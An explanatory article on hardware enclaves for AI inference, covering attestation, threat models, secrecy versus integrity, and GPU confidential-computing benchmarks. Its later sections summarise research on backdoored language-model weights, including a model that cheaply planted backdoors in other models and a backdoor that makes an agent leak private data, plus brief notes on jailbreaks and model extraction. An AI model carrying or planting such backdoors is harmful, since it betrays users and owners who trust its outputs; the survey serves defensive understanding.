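# Enclaves for deep learning inference: protecting secrets and protecting outputs

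## What is an enclave, and what does it do for a neural network?

An enclave is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. It is also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Depending on the design, it holds a single process, a container or a whole virtual machine, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Enclaves matter for neural networks because a network often runs on a computer that belongs to someone else.

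A neural network computes its output from its input and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running the trained network on an input is called inference. A company that rents a server for inference puts its weights and its customers' questions on another company's machine. Whoever controls that machine could copy the weights and questions, which would be a loss of confidentiality. They could also alter the answers or substitute a cheaper model, which would be a failure of integrity. Enclaves protect against both dangers, within limits that depend on the type of enclave and on who the attacker is.

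### The path of a request

Suppose a user sends a question to a language model in a cloud data centre. The text crosses the internet encrypted, and software on the server decrypts it. On an ordinary server, it is then stored in main memory as readable text.

A program called the tokeniser, which runs on the server's central processor (CPU), turns the text into numbers. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the method that most current language models use. The tokeniser splits the text into words and each word into single characters, and looks up each character in a vocabulary table. It then checks a second table for neighbouring pieces that it may join, joins the highest-priority pair, and repeats until no pair is left to join. In the paper's example, the word "BPE" and the space before it become two tokens, one for the space and "B" and the other for "PE".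 The text, both tables and the token numbers are all in main memory.

The server copies the token numbers over the PCIe bus to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The weights are already in the GPU's memory because the server loaded them from disk, through main memory, when it started the model. The GPU replaces each token number with a vector and passes the vectors through the network's layers. A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give *Wx*, and these products make up most of the computation. Non-linear functions, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, separate the linear layers. Without them, adding layers would be pointless, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one: *W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x*. The values that pass from one layer to the next are called activations. A language model also stores some of the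 values it computed for earlier tokens in a KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, copies it to main memory and converts it to text, and the loop starts again for the next token. An artificial version of this loop in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives an idea of the traffic between the CPU and GPU. It has 36 layers with five matrix products each and one output layer. To produce one more token for each of eight requests, the CPU sends the GPU about 181 separate commands, and the step takes about 2.6 milliseconds without protection.

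The machine's operator can access almost everything on this path. According to Asad and Grunseid, four parties with enough privilege could read the prompt, the generated tokens, the KV cache and the weights: the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the host operating system, another customer on the same machine, and a person with physical access to it. A party that can write to the same memory can edit the prompt before it reaches the tokeniser, change weights, or replace a token on its way back to the user.

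### The parties and the two settings

An inference request involves three parties. The model owner holds the rights to the weights. The user supplies the input and wants a correct output. The host is the machine, its operating system and its operator, and the model owner or the user may have reason to distrust it. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) observe that these roles usually belong to different organisations that do not trust one another.

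In the cloud setting, the user and the model owner both need to keep secrets from the host. Anthropic, which has studied confidential inference with the security firm Pattern Labs, cites the security of its weights as one main reason for the work. It also wants users' data to be readable only on servers that can be shown to be trustworthy. Sometimes one organisation fills two roles. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, is meant to hide the messages from both the cloud provider and Meta itself.

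In the second setting, a proprietary model runs on a customer's phone. The prompt never leaves its owner, but the weights are now held by the person most able to copy them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, point out that a model may cost millions of dollars to develop and that users can break the protections of a phone's operating system. They cite earlier findings that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected. Other apps encrypt the model file, but the weights must be decrypted in memory while the model runs, and an attacker can copy them from there.

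Research on this setting focuses heavily on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concern intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers deal with adversarial inputs, which trick a model into giving a wrong answer, but the review found no papers on defending against them. An enclave would not stop these attacks, because it would still run the model faithfully on the misleading input.

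### Isolation and memory encryption

An enclave relies on three functions: isolation, memory encryption and attestation. The first two work together. In Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect whole virtual machines, data are readable only inside the processor package. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that the processor encrypts each cache line, a small block of memory, before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that is unique to each virtual machine and that no software can read. If a hypervisor tries to read the protected memory, the hardware returns zeros.

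Encryption hides data but does not stop an attacker from overwriting it with garbage or an old copy. In its white paper on the rival technology SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) says that a virtual machine reading its private memory must get either the value it last wrote or an error. To enforce this rule, the hardware keeps a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and it blocks writes by anyone else. TDX instead lets the outsider write and detects the damage afterwards. Each cache line of a protected virtual machine carries an ownership bit, which a write from outside clears. When the virtual machine next reads that line, the processor marks it as poisoned, and Intel's management software can shut the machine down. An optional mode adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line, which also detects changes made directly in the memory chips.

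An enclave cannot keep all its memory private, because prompts have to come in and answers have to go out. Confidential virtual machines, such as TDX and SEV-SNP, therefore set aside some shared memory that the host and other devices can reach. The hardware does not protect this memory, so software inside the virtual machine must encrypt whatever it puts there. Data for the GPU also go from private memory to shared memory and then across the PCIe bus, as *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes.

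### Attestation and the release of keys

A remote user cannot see whether a model is running in an enclave, so a dishonest host could run it on an ordinary server and claim otherwise. Attestation addresses this with a signed hardware report of the software in the enclave, and the parties withhold their secrets until they have checked it. Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure in TDX as follows.

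1. While the hypervisor loads the first pages of the virtual machine, the TDX module, a piece of software that Intel has signed, computes a cryptographic hash of their contents in blocks of 256 bytes. This fingerprint is the measurement of the machine's virtual firmware. The operating system and applications come later and go into further registers by the rule *new value = SHA384(old value ‖ measurement)*, where ‖ means that one string follows the other. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that starts late can add to the record but cannot erase what came before it.
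2. The verifier, a remote party who wants proof, sends a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the host from replaying an old report.
3. Software inside the virtual machine requests a report. It contains the measurements, the version of the platform's security software and a 64-byte field for the nonce. The processor seals the report with a secret key that only it holds, which means that nobody outside the machine can check the seal yet.
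4. A small Intel enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks the seal and signs the report with a key for which Intel has issued a chain of certificates. The signed version is called a quote.
5. The verifier looks for its nonce, follows the certificates up to Intel, makes sure that Intel has revoked none of them and that the platform's software is up to date, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
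6. If everything matches, the verifier sends the secret over an encrypted channel.

The last step is vulnerable because a compromised machine could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine enclave elsewhere, return that enclave's quote, and collect the secret itself. To prevent this, the enclave creates a fresh key pair and places a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field. The quote then ties the public key to the enclave, which alone holds the private key.

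For a neural network, the secret is typically the key that decrypts the weights. The model owner encrypts the weights before they leave its premises and runs a server that releases the key only to an enclave that presents a valid quote. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* applies the same protection to the whole software package around the model, so a copy is unusable outside a verified enclave. Users can also verify the enclave's quote before sending a prompt.

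A GPU needs its own attestation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces the procedure on Nvidia's H100. Software inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates leading up to Nvidia, then a signed report with 64 measurement records, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The GPU runs programs only after this check succeeds, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Attestation identifies the software and hardware at the time of the check, but it does not prove that a particular model produced a particular answer.

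### Types of enclave

| Type | What it encloses | How it protects memory | How others check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave (Intel SGX) | One process | Encryption of a limited memory area | Quote that leads up to Intel |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" with its own small operating system | Access control, no encryption | Secure boot of the trusted software |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | A virtual machine with its operating system | Encryption with one key per machine, and ownership checks | Signed report that leads up to Intel or AMD |
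| GPU enclave (Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell) | One or more GPUs that belong to a confidential virtual machine | Firewall around GPU memory, encryption on the link to the CPU | Signed report that leads up to Nvidia |

Enclaves differ in how much software they enclose. A process enclave leaves out the operating system, so the user has to trust little code, but SGX slows down sharply once a program outgrows the protected memory. A confidential virtual machine has room for a large model and runs existing software, but the user must trust the complete operating system inside it.

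TrustZone, which is common on phones, splits the processor into a secure and a non-secure state and reserves up to eight continuous stretches of memory for the secure one. This secure memory is scarce compared with what language models need. Wang and colleagues note that the weights of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, take up 8 gigabytes even when compressed, while phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory.

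A GPU enclave depends on a confidential virtual machine, which it extends. The two agree on keys and use them to encrypt the user's data and the model's weights before these pass through the shared memory between them. The host can still see some of the control traffic there. On the H100, Gu and colleagues saw certain commands that were signed but not encrypted, and the accompanying queue pointers and progress signals were neither signed nor encrypted. They also found that the H100 does not encrypt the protected region of its own memory, which can cover some 90% of the total, but relies on a firewall to control access to it. Asad and Grunseid's description of the weights as encrypted in GPU memory therefore overstates the protection, at least on the H100. In servers with eight Hopper GPUs, traffic between GPUs is also unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.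 The slowdown for language models is moderate. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on the H100.

### The usual threat model

A threat model specifies which attackers a system should withstand. AMD trusts its own chip, the security processor on it and the software inside the virtual machine. It treats everything else as malicious and possibly working together: the hypervisor, the host's firmware, device drivers, other virtual machines and plug-in devices. This is stricter than for AMD's two earlier generations, when it assumed the hypervisor was benign but possibly buggy. Users of TDX must similarly trust Intel, including its certificate service and its claim that the signed software matches its published source code.

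The vendors' security guarantees exclude several kinds of attack. No vendor guarantees availability, because a host can always refuse to run the enclave or cut its power. The guarantees also largely exclude side channels, which leak information through timing, memory addresses or power use. AMD leaves it to programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't reveal secrets, and it repeats that position in its *TDXRay* bulletin, a response to researchers who traced the memory accesses of TDX machines.

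Physical attacks are the most contested exclusion. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" among Nvidia's goals, and give listening devices on the PCIe bus and the memory bus as examples. But the CPU protects the system's main memory, and CPU makers promise less. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers read secrets with a device on the memory bus. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no remedy because physical attacks were out of scope, and Intel (2025) took the same position. A buyer who reads only Nvidia's list would therefore expect more protection than the whole machine provides.

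The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this exclusion of physical attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), he grants that the attacks require physical access but replies that this is the very threat enclaves exist to counter. How much the exclusion matters depends on the attacker. It matters little if the attacker is another customer of the same cloud or an intruder who has broken into the hypervisor remotely. But a cloud operator has the machines in its own building, so if the user suspects the operator, the exclusion removes much of the protection the user wanted. Intel advises users to find out who has physical control of a platform and suggests that platform owners can show during attestation which machines are theirs, but users who rely on this still have to trust the operator's building and staff.

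The difficulty is even greater on a phone, because the suspected thief has physical possession of the device. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and they look to future hardware for a solution.

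## How does stealing a secret differ from corrupting an answer?

A host that reads a user's question does a different kind of damage from one that changes the answer, and a defence against one may give no protection against the other. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) defines both kinds precisely. In its setting, a client (the user) has an input *x* and wants the output *F(x)* of a neural network *F* that runs on a server (the host). The server may cheat in any way that a realistic amount of computing power allows.

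### The formal definitions

The client and the server exchange messages. At the end, the client either accepts an output *ỹ* or stops with the symbol ⊥, which means that something went wrong. A system has *t*-integrity if, for every network, every input and every cheating server,

Pr[*ỹ* ∉ {*F(x)*, ⊥}] < *t*.

The client accepts a wrong answer with a probability below *t*, which designers can make very small. Slalom, a system that Tramèr and Boneh built around an enclave, has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of accepting a wrong result from the host for a 50-layer network.

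Stopping does not violate integrity, so a protocol that always stops would satisfy the definition. To exclude such useless protocols, Tramèr and Boneh separately require that the client gets *F(x)* whenever the server is honest. A dishonest server can still refuse to answer, which is a failure of availability.

A system has input privacy if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′*, no realistic computation can tell apart the records of everything the server observes while handling each one. This is a much stronger guarantee than hiding the exact wording of the input. For example, if the host already knows that a patient asked about either diabetes or a broken leg, it still cannot do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing which.

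Model privacy towards the server is defined the same way, with two networks in place of two inputs. The server cannot tell whether it is running *F* or some other network *F′*, though it may learn rough facts such as the network's size. This property matters when someone other than the host owns the weights.

If the host owns the weights, it may instead want model privacy towards the client, meaning that the client learns no more about *F* than *F(x)* reveals. This guarantee is only meaningful for a fixed *F*, so the host must first commit to one network, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It must then convince the client that the answer came from that network, the same one that serves everybody else.

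A system can have some of these properties and lack others. Slalom provides integrity and input privacy and hides the model from the client, but the host can see the weights.

### Four differences between the threats

An attacker can steal a secret without changing anything, but corrupting an answer requires changing something, such as the prompt, the program, the output or a few bits of the weights in GPU memory. Mo and colleagues use the standard term "honest-but-curious" for an attacker who carries out the computation correctly and tries to learn from it. On a phone, stealing a model can be as simple as copying a file. One corruption attack reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues tampers with the software that prepares the model's inputs, and it had a success rate of 82% in a study of 320 mobile apps. An attacker who wants to steal secrets may also interfere in order to see more.

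Victims are less likely to notice a stolen secret than a corrupted answer, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and the user still gets the right answer. The formal definitions reflect this by giving integrity a warning signal, ⊥, and input privacy none, since nothing the client receives depends on whether the host kept a copy. A corrupted answer reaches the victim, and sometimes it is obviously wrong. In an example from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a user asks a chatbot why their shadow is the wrong colour, and the reply warns of a fatal disease and demands a deposit in cryptocurrency for the cure. Most people would suspect a hack. But if the host shifts a credit score by a few points or substitutes a cheaper model, the answer looks normal, and the user needs some kind of check to discover the problem.

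The two harms also differ in whether they can be undone. A user who detects a wrong answer can discard it and repeat the computation, on another machine if necessary. The owner of a leaked weight file cannot recall it. Changing passwords or keys does not help, because the file runs on any suitable computer, and training a replacement model is expensive and leaves the old copy in circulation. Users can change some leaked inputs, such as passwords, but not others, such as a medical diagnosis.

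An integrity check can come after the computation, but it has to come before anyone acts on the answer. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign, recomputing the image classification after the crash doesn't help. Protection for a secret, by contrast, has to be in place before the secret arrives.

Finally, the victims are different. A leaked prompt harms the user. Leaked weights harm the model owner and can also harm the people whose data trained the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list an attack that, in tests on five datasets of human activity, determined with 92% accuracy whether a model's training data included a particular record. A wrong answer harms the user and anyone else who relies on it, such as a patient whose doctor consulted the model. It can also harm the model owner if customers blame the model for an answer that the host altered.

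The table shows what each party gains from each property.

| Party | Input privacy | Model privacy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Keeps questions and answers from the host | Gains little directly | Gets the agreed model's answer or a warning |
| Model owner | Can promise customers that the host cannot read their data | Keeps the weights from the host and from users | Avoids blame for answers its model did not give |
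| Host | Can show customers that it cannot read their data | Can attract customers who own valuable models | Can show that it did the work it charged for |
| Outsiders | Protects people whom the prompt mentions | Protects people whose data trained the model | Protects people who rely on the answer |

Research on phones concentrates on theft, perhaps partly because the model owner decides how to package the model and bears the loss if someone copies it, while a wrong answer mostly harms other people.

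### Why neither property implies the other

An attacker can alter encrypted data without reading it. Suppose an enclave computes a risk score from 0 to 99 and sends it to the user through the host. To hide the score, the enclave adds a secret random number that it shares with the user, and subtracts 100 if the total reaches 100. If the score is 20 and the random number is 57, the host sees 77. Every score from 0 to 99 is equally compatible with 77, so the host learns nothing about the score. But it can add 30, subtract 100 and pass on 7. The user then subtracts 57, gets −50, adds 100 and reads a score of 50, which is 30 higher than the real one.

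This kind of encryption, a one-time pad, keeps data perfectly confidential if the random number is truly random and nobody uses it twice, but it does not protect integrity. Slalom hides data from an untrusted GPU in a similar way, which is why Tramèr and Boneh add a separate check on the GPU's results. Hardware can also protect confidentiality without protecting integrity. Mo and colleagues list the first version of AMD's protected virtual machines, from 2016, as providing only confidentiality, but credit Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone with both properties.

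The reverse case is a public computation with a result that anyone can verify. If a host is asked for two factors of 8,051 and returns 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, even though neither the question nor the answer is secret. Some blockchains use this idea on a large scale. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, a system called a zkRollup processes a batch of transactions and produces a short proof that the result is correct. The blockchain can then accept the result without repeating the work, and the transactions remain public.

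Tramèr and Boneh compared a simple SGX enclave, which protects both secrets and outputs, with two cryptographic systems for neural networks that each protect only one. SafetyNets proves that an output is correct but hides neither the input nor the model. Gazelle hides the input from the host and the weights from the user, but doesn't prove to the user that the answer is right. SafetyNets had at most 1/200 of the enclave's throughput, and Gazelle at most 1/1,000.

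### How one failure can cause the other

In a real system, the two properties depend on each other. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives another example, in which a user sends a medical question over an encrypted connection to an enclave, but someone has changed the program inside so that it forwards every prompt to an insurance company. The secret leaks even though the connection and the memory encryption both work as intended. Attestation would expose the altered program, but Mo and colleagues warn that if the expected program itself has a security flaw, the enclave guarantees neither confidentiality nor integrity.

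A leak can also destroy integrity. Someone who steals the key that signs attestation reports can run any software and sign a report that describes a genuine enclave. ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker steal secrets using only software, made this possible. A model owner who trusts the forged report will release the key to the weights, giving the attacker access to the model as well.

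In Slalom, the enclave checks the GPU's output *y* by multiplying it by a secret random vector *s* and comparing the product with the expected value. A host that knew *s* could add any error *e* for which *e·s* = 0, and the wrong result would pass. Even an enclave service that handles only public data and public weights must therefore keep some secrets to prove that its answers are correct.

### What a perfect enclave leaves open

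Even a flawless enclave would not stop an attacker who uses the model's normal inputs and outputs, or who tampers with the weights before they reach the enclave.

#### Copying a model by querying it

Keeping a model private from the client doesn't stop the client from learning whatever the answers reveal, and many answers together can reveal a lot. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can do it with someone else's. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces research on such copying to 2016, when Tramèr and others showed how to extract simple models through public interfaces. In 2024, another group used carefully designed queries to recover part of the weights of commercial language models.

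Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory about such campaigns. The advisory names six Chinese companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). An enclave around the American models would have made no difference, because it would have treated these exchanges like any other customer's.

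It is harder to say how much the copiers gain. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six copying methods. Each trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model averaged between 56% and 61% on six tests, depending on the method. But with the simplest method, which trains directly on the answers, accuracy was about the same after 100 queries as after 10,000. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much copiers would gain from millions of exchanges.

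In the same study, two of the detectors recognised a method that generates its own question templates and follow-up questions, but they could barely distinguish ordinary-looking questions from normal traffic. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), detection is difficult because each query is plausible on its own and the suspicious pattern emerges only over many requests. To find it, an operator has to analyse the requests together. An enclave that hides prompts from the operator makes this harder, unless the monitoring software also runs inside an enclave.

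#### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can mislead a model by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Mo and colleagues call this an attack on integrity because it makes inference go wrong. Under Tramèr and Boneh's definition it is not one, because the host returned *F(x)* for exactly the *x* it received. An enclave can enforce integrity only in Tramèr and Boneh's narrower sense.

Training a model to resist such inputs helps only partly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of image classifiers trained this way, against an attacker who could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. The accuracy of one classifier fell from 75.0% to 53.6%, and that of another from 75.3% to 38.8%. Resistance also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where the most robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) scored 4.6 to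 15.1 percentage points below the median ordinary model.

Language models have a similar weakness, since carefully worded prompts can make them ignore their safety training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

An enclave can make adversarial attacks somewhat harder by hiding the weights, which an attacker could otherwise use to calculate the most effective changes to an input. But secrecy is a weak defence. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list GenDroid, an attack on mobile models that had a 99% success rate with 77 queries and no access to the weights.

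#### Weights with a backdoor

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Attestation can help show that an enclave loaded the exact file the model owner supplied. But if someone tampered with the file before the owner supplied it, attestation shows only that the enclave loaded the tampered version unchanged.

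Tampering has become cheap. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model, given a plain-text description of the goal, planted backdoors in three small open models. A complete run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. The altered models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the backdoors.

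Backdoors can be detected, but not reliably. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner on 22 models. The scanner flagged four of the five backdoored models and marked the fifth as suspicious, but it also marked all 17 clean models as suspicious. A buyer could use it to reject some backdoored models but not to confirm that a model is clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights, without running the model, but attackers who adapted to the detection rules could defeat them.

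Digital signatures would at least let buyers check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has introduced them, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few publishers use them and that platforms have no common standard for verifying models. A signature also doesn't protect buyers against a publisher who planted the backdoor.

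Corrupted weights can also leak secrets. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a language model with a backdoor that makes it send private data to an attacker when it works as an agent, meaning it can use software tools. Existing scanners look for malicious code that runs when a user loads the file, but do not examine how the model behaves afterwards. Inside an enclave, such a model could read the prompts that the enclave hides from the host. To contain it, the software around the model would have to restrict where the agent can send data.

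## Can the whole model run inside protected hardware?

The simplest way to protect both secrets and outputs is to put the whole model inside an enclave. The weights, the user's input and all the activations then stay behind one boundary, and the answer is encrypted before it leaves. The designer does not have to decide which layers are sensitive or check results from a processor outside the enclave. For years, though, enclaves were too small for this and could not use a GPU.

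### The memory limit of SGX

Much of the early research used Intel's SGX, which encloses a single process. The first SGX processors set aside 128 MB of protected memory for all the enclaves on a machine. VGG16, an image classifier that researchers often used as a test case, has about 138 million weights, which take up over 500 MB at four bytes each.

An enclave could exceed the limit by paging. When it needed a 4-kilobyte page that was not in protected memory, the processor left the enclave and the operating system chose another page to move out. The hardware encrypted the outgoing page and recorded its version so that the host could not return an old copy. It then decrypted and checked the page the enclave needed. Paging suits VGG16 poorly because the network uses every weight for every image, always in the same order. By the time it reached its last layer, the later weights had pushed out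 the earlier ones, which had to be loaded again for the next image. That meant moving up to 135,000 pages per image.

Researchers responded by managing the memory themselves. A system called Occlumency loaded each layer's weights only when the layer was about to run. *Vessels* (2020) found that existing software wasted memory by allocating large amounts and rarely reusing it. Vessels analyses a model in advance to determine which memory it needs and when, then creates an enclave with a small memory pool that the layers share. The layers can share memory because most activations are no longer needed once the next layer has processed them.

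Later Intel server processors raised the memory limit to hundreds of gigabytes, but an SGX enclave still runs on the CPU, which is far slower than a GPU at multiplying large matrices. To get around this, a system can either send the multiplications to a GPU that the enclave does not trust or include the GPU in the protected hardware.

### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Nvidia took the second approach with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200), then with Blackwell (the B200 and B300). These GPUs have a confidential mode that lets them work as part of a confidential virtual machine. Existing applications run without changes, but the underlying process is complicated. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed that process on an H100 by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's driver and the chip.

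When the virtual machine starts, the driver inside it and a small processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. A prompt or a block of weights then travels to the GPU in three steps.

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data in private memory and adds an authentication tag, a short code that depends on both the data and the key.
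2. It copies the encrypted data to a bounce buffer, a staging area in the shared memory that the GPU can reach.
3. A copy engine, a unit of the GPU that moves data, fetches the contents over the PCIe bus, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the protected region of GPU memory.

Results return by the same path. If the host alters a message, the tag no longer matches. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both ends also count their messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails the check if the host resends it.

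Other hardware rules limit how data can leave the GPU. Once a computing unit has accessed the protected region, the GPU blocks that unit from all memory outside it. Copy engines can carry data out, but they encrypt it first. A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells that a host normally uses to configure the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this firewall with about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether these leaks matter.

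A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange activations over a fast connection called NVLink. For Hopper, Nvidia (2025) supports this only when a server assigns all eight of its GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. That keeps other customers off the NVLink connections, which Hopper does not encrypt. Nvidia's August 2025 software limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU, but Nvidia has since raised the limit to eight.

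NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that the platform was entering volume production and was due to reach customers in the autumn.

### Checking both processors before releasing the key

A genuine GPU offers no protection if the virtual machine that controls it is compromised, because the virtual machine handles the data before encryption and holds the keys for its link to the GPU. A model owner therefore needs evidence about both. In the arrangement Nvidia describes, an attestation service checks one signed bundle containing the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements of the virtual machine, and the model owner releases the key to the weights only if both pass.

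The GPU signs its report with a key derived from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so the signature depends on both the chip and the firmware.

The check normally happens once, at start-up, and does not slow down individual requests. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the joint check of an Intel TDX virtual machine and an H200 took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. A real deployment would probably take longer, since the researchers ran the verifier on the same machine, stored the certificates in advance, and skipped one signature check because their hardware was pre-production.

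### Which memory is encrypted

Like the H100's own memory, some of what lies inside the boundary is isolated but not encrypted.

| Where the data are | Hopper | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Bounce buffers and the PCIe bus | Encrypted, except for some control data | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Isolated, not encrypted | Sources disagree; probably isolated only |
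| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, which matters to anyone who wants to protect weights from a physical attack. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100, a close relative of the B200, adds memory encryption, and Asad and Grunseid describe data in the B200's memory as encrypted. Neither work tested this. No cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode when the first appeared, and the second is a performance study that assumes the hardware is secure. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both Hopper and Blackwell store weights unencrypted in GPU memory, because encrypting and decrypting them at every access would be too slow.

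*CloakLM* is not fully reliable on these details either, since it describes NVLink as encrypted on both generations, which contradicts Nvidia's documentation for Hopper. But Nvidia's release notes lend some support to its account of GPU memory. Nvidia mentions encrypted memory traffic for another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU, but not for the B200. The B200's memory sits in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to tap. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who opened such a package would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia therefore probably encrypts memory traffic where an attacker could reach the wires and relies on isolation elsewhere.

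### The cost in speed

Three research teams and Nvidia published benchmarks in 2026 comparing confidential mode with normal operation. All four used Intel TDX on the CPU side. The main measure is throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second across all requests.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion, on a rented Google Cloud server with one H100. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on one H200, with 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. Asad and Grunseid switched confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks. They work for Confidential.ai and may not be neutral. Nvidia tested Qwen3.5-397B on its newer B300.

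The studies calculate losses differently, so the table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput. At a 20% loss, a server that normally produces 100 tokens per second produces 80.

| Study | GPU | Model | Load | Throughput loss | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 new requests per second | 15.0% | About 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests per second | 17.5% | About 15% |
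| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1 to 64 | Probably 39% falling to 26% | 74% falling to 35% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | 51% at 64 requests |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Not given |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 requests at once | About 3% | Not given |
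| Nvidia, modified software | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | 0.9–8.1% |

Wang and colleagues calculate their reported throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% by dividing the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed. Schambach and colleagues probably did the same for their reported overheads of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. A true 35% loss of throughput would lengthen the time per token by about 54%, but they measured an increase of 35%.

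Users also notice the wait for the first token. In Wang and colleagues' test, protection increased it by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for the larger model, but these figures are a poor guide to normal service because requests arrived several times faster than the server could handle them. The average wait for Mistral was already 280 seconds without protection, presumably spent mostly in a queue.

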